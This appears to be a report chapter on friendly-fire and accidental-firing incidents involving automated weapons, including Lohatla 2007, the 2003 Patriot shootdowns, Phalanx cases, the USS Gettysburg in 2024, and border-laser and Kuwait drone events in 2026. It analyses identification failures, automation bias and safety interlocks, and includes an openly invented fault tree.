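An uncrewed jet may return to base with bombs because it found no target or because a rack failed to release a bomb. Its software should leave live mode as the aircraft leaves the engagement zone, and ground crews should make the weapons safe before they start other work. If the software stays in live mode, the aircraft could taxi past friendly vehicles with its sensors still searching for targets.

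A bomb can fall only if the interlock that blocks release on the ground fails and the rack either receives a release signal or gives way. The warhead can explode as designed only if the bomb's safe-and-arm device also fails. Even with a working device, a bomb can explode in a fuel fire, as happened on the Forrestal.

A loitering munition can arm once it has sensed its launch. If it returns for recovery, it may land still armed, with its explosive train complete, unless its designers gave it a reliable way to return to a safe state. If it is armed, a hard landing or a handler's mistake could set off the warhead without the software choosing any target.

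### Why a base is a hard setting

Target recognition is likely to be less reliable at a base than over a battlefield. The force's own trucks, radars and aircraft can resemble the enemy's in shape, heat or radar return, and both sides may use the same models. Identification friend or foe systems help little on the ground because parked aircraft often have their transponders off, and most trucks and people do not carry one. Developers may also have trained the software on aerial images of vehicles in open country, not on images of a half-dismantled vehicle three metres away under workshop lights.

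Distance normally protects a weapon's own crew. Many weapons have a minimum range, the shortest distance at which they can aim properly or at which the warhead arms. Technicians, drivers and guards on a base work much closer to the weapon than that. A warhead may not explode so close, but the impact of a shell or a fast drone can still kill, and an operator has almost no time to intervene.

A base also stores fuel and ammunition close to the aircraft that need them, so a single shot can do much more damage than its warhead alone would. At the air base in N'Djamena, Chad, an Su-25 attack jet accidentally fired rockets while people were working on it. By one account, the rockets passed through an empty storage tank, narrowly missed a French transport plane and hit the home of the Chadian air force's commander, killing two adults and two children. If the tank had been full of fuel, the toll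 might have been much higher.

Designers should expect these conditions. Hall explains that American joint weapons need a safety review that covers storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. But servicing often requires people to remove the protections that the review relies on. A technician may have to open a cover, connect a cable or bypass an interlock to test a firing circuit.

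### The drone that did not kill its operator

No public report seems to describe an autonomous weapon that activated inside a friendly base and chose a friendly target there. A widely shared story from 2023 appeared to describe a similar case, in which an American military drone had supposedly attacked its own operator in a simulation.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. It spread after the society published a summary of his talk. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who said the service had run no such simulation and the story was a "hypothetical thought experiment".

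Hamilton agreed. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a notice on 2 June in which he admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the idea came from outside the military. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) reports that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

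The story is therefore not evidence that such an attack has happened or of how likely one is. It also draws attention to an unusual kind of failure, in which software finds a way around its training. A gun that starts in live mode after a bad update can be dangerous just by carrying out its ordinary instructions in the wrong place.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The weapon was an Oerlikon GDF Mk V, a Swiss-designed towed gun with two 35 mm barrels. Early reports described it as a computerised gun that had gone out of control.

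The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a more careful account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns, each with a crew of four, stood in a row 20 metres apart. They were to fire at ground targets 1.5 to 2 km away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition, but another battery had completed the same exercise two days earlier, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each gun.

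The guns had two firing modes. In electric mode the barrels moved freely within safety limits set in a computer. In manual mode, which the crews used that day, they aimed the gun and then clamped the barrel in position.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the row jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota called normal drill. When the crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row, killing or injuring members of the crews beside it.

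Accounts conflict on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's published text gives less than a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. None of these fits the gun's usual rate of 550 rounds a minute per barrel. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds and eight shots a little under one. In any case, the soldiers had no time to take cover, because a shell at the gun's normal muzzle velocity would cross the whole 140-metre row in about an eighth of a second.

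#### Was the fault mechanical or in the software?

An army spokesman said on the first day that he assumed the problem was mechanical. However, IOL's *9 killed in army horror* also quotes him as saying that the computerised gun had jammed, there had been some sort of explosion, and the gun had then fired uncontrollably.

In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, gave a purely mechanical explanation. He suggested that a shell had jammed in the breech and gone off, igniting other ammunition and spinning the turret. He called the incident a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control".

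Richard Young, an electronics engineer, disagreed. His company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South Africa's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down.

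Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of the Mk V, and that South Africa had automated the guns anyway. An arms embargo had kept Oerlikon out of that work. He suspected faulty software and missing interlocks, and wanted investigators to examine the programs that controlled the gun's aiming and motors.

The military board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. Its technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out negligence and a software glitch.

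The evidence for a mechanical cause is stronger. Sheared pins in other guns are physical evidence of a recurring weakness, whereas Young was reasoning from trials about a decade earlier. The guns at Lohatla were also in manual mode, so the software that enforced the safety limits was apparently not in use. Since the crew had just resumed firing, a gun that broke loose while firing would have been enough to explain the burst, without a computer starting it.

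The broken connection only partly explains the deaths. The barrel was supposed to be clamped, and end-stops should have stopped the gun before it pointed at the next crew. These devices physically keep the gun within a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it reaches the edge. After the findings came out, Young told Engelbrecht that the end-stops had apparently not been in place. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, later asked in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* why the fixed pins that limit the firing area had not held the gun, and whether anyone had been negligent.

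The board's full report might answer this, but the government did not release it with the findings. A spokesman for Lekota had said that publication of the whole report was unlikely (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008), and Groenewald was still asking for it when he questioned a later minister. Young's objection about end-stops does not depend on his software theory, because a broken pin could have started the swing and a missing stop could have let it continue.

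Lohatla was an accidental release in this report's terms, because the crew meant to fire at a distant target and nobody meant to fire along the row. No autonomous weapon selected the soldiers as targets, but such a weapon would also face the conditions at Lohatla, where a gun went straight from repair to live fire while people stood 20 metres away. A working end-stop would probably have saved lives whether the cause was a broken pin or a software fault.

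The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns after the accident, according to an official reply recorded by People's Assembly, a website that tracks South Africa's parliament. The board recommended inspection and maintenance before the guns returned to training. It also recommended a safer design, and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

### An invented fault tree

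With so few cases to count, engineers can estimate a risk by breaking it into parts. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, and they are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either of two combinations would be enough, the engineer adds their probabilities and subtracts the small probability that both occur.

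The following numbers are invented. The unwanted event is a loaded autonomous weapon firing on a friendly object after someone switches it on at a base. For simplicity, the example assumes nothing else would stop the shot.

| Invented failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone selects live mode by mistake | 1 in 1,000 start-ups |
| The software takes a friendly object for a target | 1 in 100 |
| The zone interlock fails | 1 in 1,000 |
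| A bad update defeats both the mode check and the interlock | 1 in 10,000 start-ups |

Without the bad update, the first three failures must coincide. If they are independent, the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100 million start-ups. A force that started 1,000 of these weapons once a day could expect this about once in 270 years.

The bad update puts the weapon into live mode and disables the interlock, so a mistaken identification is the only other failure needed. The probability of both is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or once in a million start-ups, and adding the original path barely changes the total. The same force could now expect an event roughly every three years. These events would probably come in clusters, because many weapons may receive the same update.

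A bad update is therefore about 100 times as dangerous as the three separate failures, although it is ten times rarer than a mistake with the mode switch. Making the switch ten times more reliable would reduce the total risk by less than 1 per cent. Catching nine out of ten bad updates before installation would reduce it to about once in nine million start-ups.

A physical barrier would help even more. Suppose crews remove the ammunition before each start-up at the base and forget only once in 1,000 times. A bad update cannot put the ammunition back, so this precaution makes both paths 1,000 times less likely, for a total of about once in a billion. That holds only if the two failures are independent. A crew rushing to get weapons ready for an attack might skip both unloading them and testing the update.

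The chance of mistaken identification is also uncertain, and it affects both paths equally. One in 100 might be reasonable for a weapon facing an empty field. If the weapon faces a row of parked trucks and the true figure is one in ten, every total above is ten times higher.

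## Why do automated defences shoot at their own side?

Most air defence hits on friendly aircraft are mistaken engagements. The launcher works as designed, but a person or a computer misidentifies the aircraft as an attacker and triggers the launch.

### How a defence classifies a track

Software joins successive radar echoes that seem to come from one object into a track. It calculates the object's speed, height and heading from the track, and can extend the path forward to estimate where the object will come down. It then compares these values with stored profiles of threats. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, a cruise missile usually flies low and level, and an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, flies straight at the radar.

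| Clue | What suggests an attack | Why it misleads near a base |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The object is as fast as a known missile | Many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of a jet |
| Height | It is very low or descending quickly | Every aircraft that lands has to descend |
| Heading | It is coming straight at the defended site | The runway is at the defended site |
| Radar return | The echo is small, like a missile's | A jet can give a weak echo when seen from the front |
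| IFF reply | The object does not answer | The transponder or the defenders' own equipment may be faulty |

Several of these clues can change together for one harmless reason. A pilot who is about to land, for example, loses height, turns towards the base and points the aircraft's nose at the radar. Software that counts these changes as separate signs of an attack will overestimate the likelihood of one. Designers can make the profiles narrower, but then a missile that flies in an unexpected way may not match any of them, and the defence may fail to act.

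Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send aircraft a radio query that friendly transponders should answer. Modern military versions encrypt both the query and the reply, so a correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because no reply may register from a friendly aircraft for several reasons. Its transponder may be dead, its code may have expired, or its fuselage may block the antenna during a turn. The defenders' interrogator may be broken, or a good reply may get lost between their receiver and their screen. Over a busy base, most aircraft with no registered reply may well be friendly, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumber attackers.

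Newer equipment solves part of this problem. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes plans to improve "lethal interrogation" on Patriot and on Aegis, the combat system of many American warships. Lethal interrogation is a final IFF signal sent before firing, using a newer encrypted standard called Mode 5. A friendly transponder should reply even in standby, but it cannot reply without power.

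### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a U.S. Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The missile killed both crew members, whom the RAF names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accidents involving automated systems, the Tornado had begun descending from 23,000 feet and was about 16 miles from the battery. The missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet.

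The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track and received no IFF reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

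The software assigned that symbol because its profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad. Its designers had based the profile on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado matched it when it started to descend. The Board thought that the profile should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Board also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the flight path was about to change. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

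The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning, so the crew probably did not know that they needed to follow the RAF's procedure for returning without IFF.

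A second, unencrypted mode might have saved them. All coalition aircraft used it, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board suspected this was because the battery was operating alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was cut off from the wider air picture, not that the weapon selected its own targets.

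Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame. An analysis in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, compares the accident to Swiss cheese, a common image in safety work for accidents that happen when the holes in several slices line up. The comparison is fair, but it can suggest that the holes were unrelated, and this accident involved a common-cause failure. Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its reasons for classifying the track as a missile. The crew then interrogated the track and got no reply, which looked like confirmation but added almost no information, because the same dead transponder explained both results.

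The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF question and answer with a controller after take-off. He also wanted engineers to change the Tornado's wiring so that any IFF failure would set off the cockpit warning. With either measure, the aircrew would learn of a fault while they could still act on it. The Board criticised the return route, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

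### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted each target checked again before a launch, but the method they chose contributed to the next shooting.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley explains that commanders left the Patriot system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but put the launchers in standby so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. Hawley is a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped the Army study these shootings.

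On 2 April 2003 a Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

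The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no missile and locked on to an F/A-18 fighter in the area. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

This case has features of both accidental release and mistaken engagement. It resembles an accidental release because the director did not mean to launch anything yet, but the software was engaging what it had classified as a missile. The standby setting worked as an interlock until the director removed it with an order that did not have the effect he intended. The words "arm and tune" had caused a similar misunderstanding on the Saratoga in 1992.

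An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews in both shootings had done what they were taught in training and by their commanders.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so the order in effect ended Patriot's role in the war. This did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

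### The American F-16

The third incident happened on 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, when an American F-16 fighter attacked a Patriot radar in Iraq without killing anyone. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, whose pilot struck the radar in response. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery.

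The F-16's pilot fired on purpose, so the shot was not automated. But a defence that misclassifies a friendly aircraft can provoke its pilot into shooting back, and the base may then lose a radar it needs against real missiles.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's performance in the war a substantial success as a missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. It hit eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or casualties.

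Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft, and the advisers gave three reasons. The encrypted IFF then in use, Mode 4, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the advisers were puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The air defence systems also shared much less information than their users assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting.

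Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in roughly 30 days, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. The advisers estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one. Patriot units probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

The rate of friendly fire can look very low or alarmingly high, depending on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts 11 engagements, and two of those, almost one in five, were against friendly aircraft. The first figure would matter more to a pilot planning a flight, and the second to an operator about to fire. Neither is a reliable estimate for another war, because two events are too few and routes, codes and equipment change.

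The advisers recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information between systems, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. They admitted that they often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Only a summary of their report is public.

### Why operators who trusted Patriot supervised it poorly

In both shootdowns a person had some chance to prevent the launch. Hawley explains why they did not partly by the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which its designers adapted from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets, and its users would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, among all kinds of aircraft, and Hawley describes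 its software as "brittle", meaning it cannot cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations.

When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because the steps needed to intercept a ballistic missile are too complex and too fast for a person to direct. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down, and Hawley believes the Army came home with too much confidence in the system. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

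The operator of a manual system looks for targets and makes a series of decisions, and so has a fairly good idea of what is in the sky. The supervisor of an automatic system mostly watches a screen on which nothing goes wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert in those conditions. When something odd does appear, they first have to work out what is happening, which may take most of the time they have to respond.

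Long periods without an error make this worse, because operators stop making checks that seem pointless. They also get less practice at the skills they would need to take over. Simulators help only partly, because instructors struggle to invent the extreme situations where a person is most needed. Hawley therefore rejects the common idea that automation reduces the need for training. A supervisor has to know how the software reaches its conclusions to recognise a bad one, and a poorly trained crew makes Patriot "a de facto fully automated system", even with someone at the console.

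Patriot's design also made it harder for operators to intervene. Hawley calls the automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without stopping it. The commanders tried to add such a point themselves by using launcher standby.

Hawley's evidence is partly personal, and he had been warning the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so he had a reason to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the RAF Board also criticised the way the crew had been trained to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board made the same criticism of Patriot crew training in general. Hawley also reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team said his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened".

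A friendly jet shown with a missile's symbol looks just like a correct result, whereas a shutdown is obvious to everyone at the console. An ABC News report from March 2003, quoted in another entry in the AI Incident Database, described almost daily problems that shut down the batteries of one unit in Kuwait. Such breakdowns might have made crews more sceptical, but they would not have shown which classifications were wrong. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot battalions had operated reliably, but their software could still have made classification errors.

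After 2003 the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short, that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He would still keep automatic operation, because if many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who distrust the system and insist on checking each track may let some through.

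### Phalanx guns at sea

The Phalanx gun, which fires on fast objects at close range, has less time to react than Patriot and no IFF of its own. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that give a false radar echo. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode. According to the usual official account, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The damage was slight. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the Silkworm.

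If that account is right, the Jarrett's gun chose the target and fired by itself, which makes this one of the clearest cases of friendly fire by an autonomous weapon. Some people familiar with the gun doubt the account, because chaff drifts slowly and Phalanx should ignore slow objects. They suspect that an operator fired a few rounds by mistake, though no public evidence supports this. In either case, the rounds hit the Missouri because it was in the line of fire, not because the gun had identified it as a missile. A gun that assesses only its target may fire regardless of what is behind it. At a base, a gun firing at a low-flying drone might hit a row of hangars behind it.

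On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The A-6 was towing a target on a long cable for gunnery practice, and the ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's engagement area. The gun then automatically selected the aircraft, which met its criteria for a target because it was airborne, fast and within range.

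### The Super Hornet shot down by USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew of the first jet watched the missile rise from the cruiser and thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers later picked them up. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle when the other missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

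On the cruiser, the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and sailors mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed and that IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working properly.

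Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and had been getting worse for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed old data, failed to show Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the right tracks. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

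These faults mattered more because of the rules in force. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, explains that a strike group under attack must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, a missing IFF reply is enough to make an aircraft a target, so a broken IFF display can put every returning jet at risk. In the Tornado case the fault was aboard the aircraft, while in the Gettysburg case it was aboard the ship doing the identifying.

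Aegis collected and presented the tracks, but investigators treated the firing as the captain's decision. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that the decision was wrong given the information available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they also found that sailors across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shooting.

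Air Force Times reports that one person, a lawyer on the strike group's staff, saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Soon afterwards someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes, long after both missiles had been launched. The investigators also thought that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, but that may have been a lot to ask, since the launches were only about a minute apart.

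U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means sailors speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. It leaves out the equipment faults. Joint training was indeed lacking, as the Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. But a Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting.

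DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* covers tests on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Gettysburg, which still had problems in 2025 with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display and the main radar. The public text does not link these problems to the Gettysburg case, but they are relevant because a captain who makes every firing decision personally still relies on that display to see what is in the air.

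### The Texas laser and Ukraine's drones

In February 2026 the American military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, a small Texas town on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to members of Congress. Funk and Toropin (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, date the shooting to Thursday 26 February. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*, establish only that lawmakers learned of it that day.

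The type of drone is also uncertain. CBP flies both small quadcopters and large Predator-type aircraft, and shooting down one would be a very different mistake from shooting down the other. Small quadcopters look like the ones smugglers use, whereas a large aircraft should have a transponder and be known to air traffic control. The Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in a joint statement only that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. They did not specify whose drone it was or which weapon had hit it, as Slayton (2026) points out in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*. Any report that names a particular model therefore needs better evidence than the official account.

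The same gap makes it hard to say how automated the shot was. The statement says the military used its legal authority against the drone, which suggests that people made the decision, but no public account explains what the laser's software had displayed or recommended. The agencies promised more cooperation and communication, so they apparently thought the shot happened because one part of the government didn't know what another was flying.

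There had been a warning about two weeks earlier, when CBP used a military laser near El Paso before the FAA and the Pentagon had met to review the risks. The FAA closed the airspace over the city, planning to keep it shut for ten days, but reopened it after about eight hours.

The military has since used lasers on the border much more often. *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down ‘Cartel-Linked’ Drones* (Llanos, 2026) reports that August saw what U.S. Northern Command called the first high-energy laser strike on such drones. In September, military officials said the weapon had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). The earlier incidents had raised questions about how the authorities identify threats, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones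 along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). The officials' count of downed drones does not answer those questions, because it does not show how many friendly drones the operators recognised and spared.

Ukrainian troops face the same problem on a far larger scale, and they have repeatedly destroyed their own drones. Both armies fly the same commercial quadcopters and similar home-made attack drones, most of which are too small and cheap to carry a military transponder. A soldier who hears one overhead has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and it is often safest to assume the drone is Russian. Jammers are even less selective, because blocking a frequency can bring down any drone that uses it, whichever side launched it. Units try to warn their neighbours before they fly, but the front is crowded and messages arrive late.

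People with guns and jammers cause most of these losses, so the losses are not evidence about autonomous weapons as such. No reliable public count separates them from losses to Russian fire, Russian jamming and ordinary malfunctions. They do suggest that an automatic counter-drone gun would struggle to identify friendly drones. Both sides fly the same airframe, so even better image recognition could not tell a friendly drone from an enemy one by appearance.

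### Would a person have done better?

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighter-bombers over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which many readers took to mean missile batteries on the ground. Preliminary reports later blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. No final investigation appears to have been published by early October, so the reasons for the error remain unknown.

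If those reports are correct, a trained pilot three times made the same kind of mistake as Patriot's software. The comparison is limited, because a fighter pilot at night or at long range also depends on radar and IFF, which might have misled the pilot.

| Case | How automatic was the firing? |
|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Fully automatic by the official account, though some suspect an operator |
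| A-6 Intruder, 1996 | The gun picked the target after an officer's early order |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified the track, and the crew launched |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, once an officer had made the launchers ready |
| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | The pilot fired |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | The captain decided, using a faulty picture |
| Fort Hancock drone, 2026 | People apparently decided; the software's role is not public |
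| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | A pilot fired, by preliminary reports |

People made the final decision in most of these cases, so requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented them. It might have saved the F/A-18, since the director had not yet decided to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's captain did approve their shots, but they were acting on wrong information. To be a real safeguard, a person needs some evidence that is independent of the sensor and IFF equipment the software relies on, such as a flight schedule or a radio call to the aircraft.

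The list is also biased against human supervisors, because an operator who doubts a missile symbol and holds fire is rarely investigated. The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not shoot at it, which became public only because investigators were examining the missiles fired at the other two.

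## Why might an autonomous weapon fail to act?

Holding fire on an unidentified aircraft saves lives if the aircraft is friendly, but may lead to deaths if it is hostile. A weapon may let an attacker through because it didn't detect the attacker or misidentified it as friendly. Someone may have switched the weapon off, or a safeguard may be preventing it from firing. Its software may have encountered conditions that its data didn't cover. The weapon may also have lost its radio link and be set to stop firing when that happens.

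Two of the best-known failures of this kind involved Phalanx and Patriot, which can fire automatically. None of the best-known failures involved software that learned to pick targets from examples.

### The drone at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. It killed six soldiers and wounded dozens of people. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's heavily redacted report, in which investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone.

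The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later, and no alarm sounded before it hit. Alarms and interceptors both normally depend on detecting the threat first, so this was probably a common-cause failure. Because the drone wasn't detected, nobody shot at it or returned to the bunkers.

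According to an unnamed official in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), the drone was a jet-powered Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone. American troops in the region were more used to a slower, propeller-driven version. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the drone dived vertically, which made it hard to tell which direction it had come from. Both the speed and the dive could help explain the failure, because a radar has fewer chances to detect a faster drone and many ground radars cannot detect objects directly overhead. The Army redacted more than 50 pages of its report, and the public evidence does not show whether either factor mattered.

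It is also unclear what defences the post had against the drone. The Army stated that all American bases in Kuwait had "layered defence capabilities" against missiles and drones. But Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, complained to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Hindustan Times reports that wounded soldiers also said the Army had turned down a request for more drone defences because it lacked the resources. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that survivors' accounts often conflicted sharply with the Army's conclusions.

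Both sides could be partly right. The port may have had no weapon assigned to it but still been covered by defences elsewhere in Kuwait. CBS News reports that American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes. If the port had no weapon of its own, better targeting software would have made no difference there. The case is good evidence that an attacker can reach a base undetected, but it does not show that an autonomous weapon malfunctioned.

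### The clock at Dhahran

A defence can also detect a threat and then lose it, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran did on 25 February 1991. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains how the timing error described earlier stopped the battery from tracking an incoming Scud, a short-range ballistic missile.

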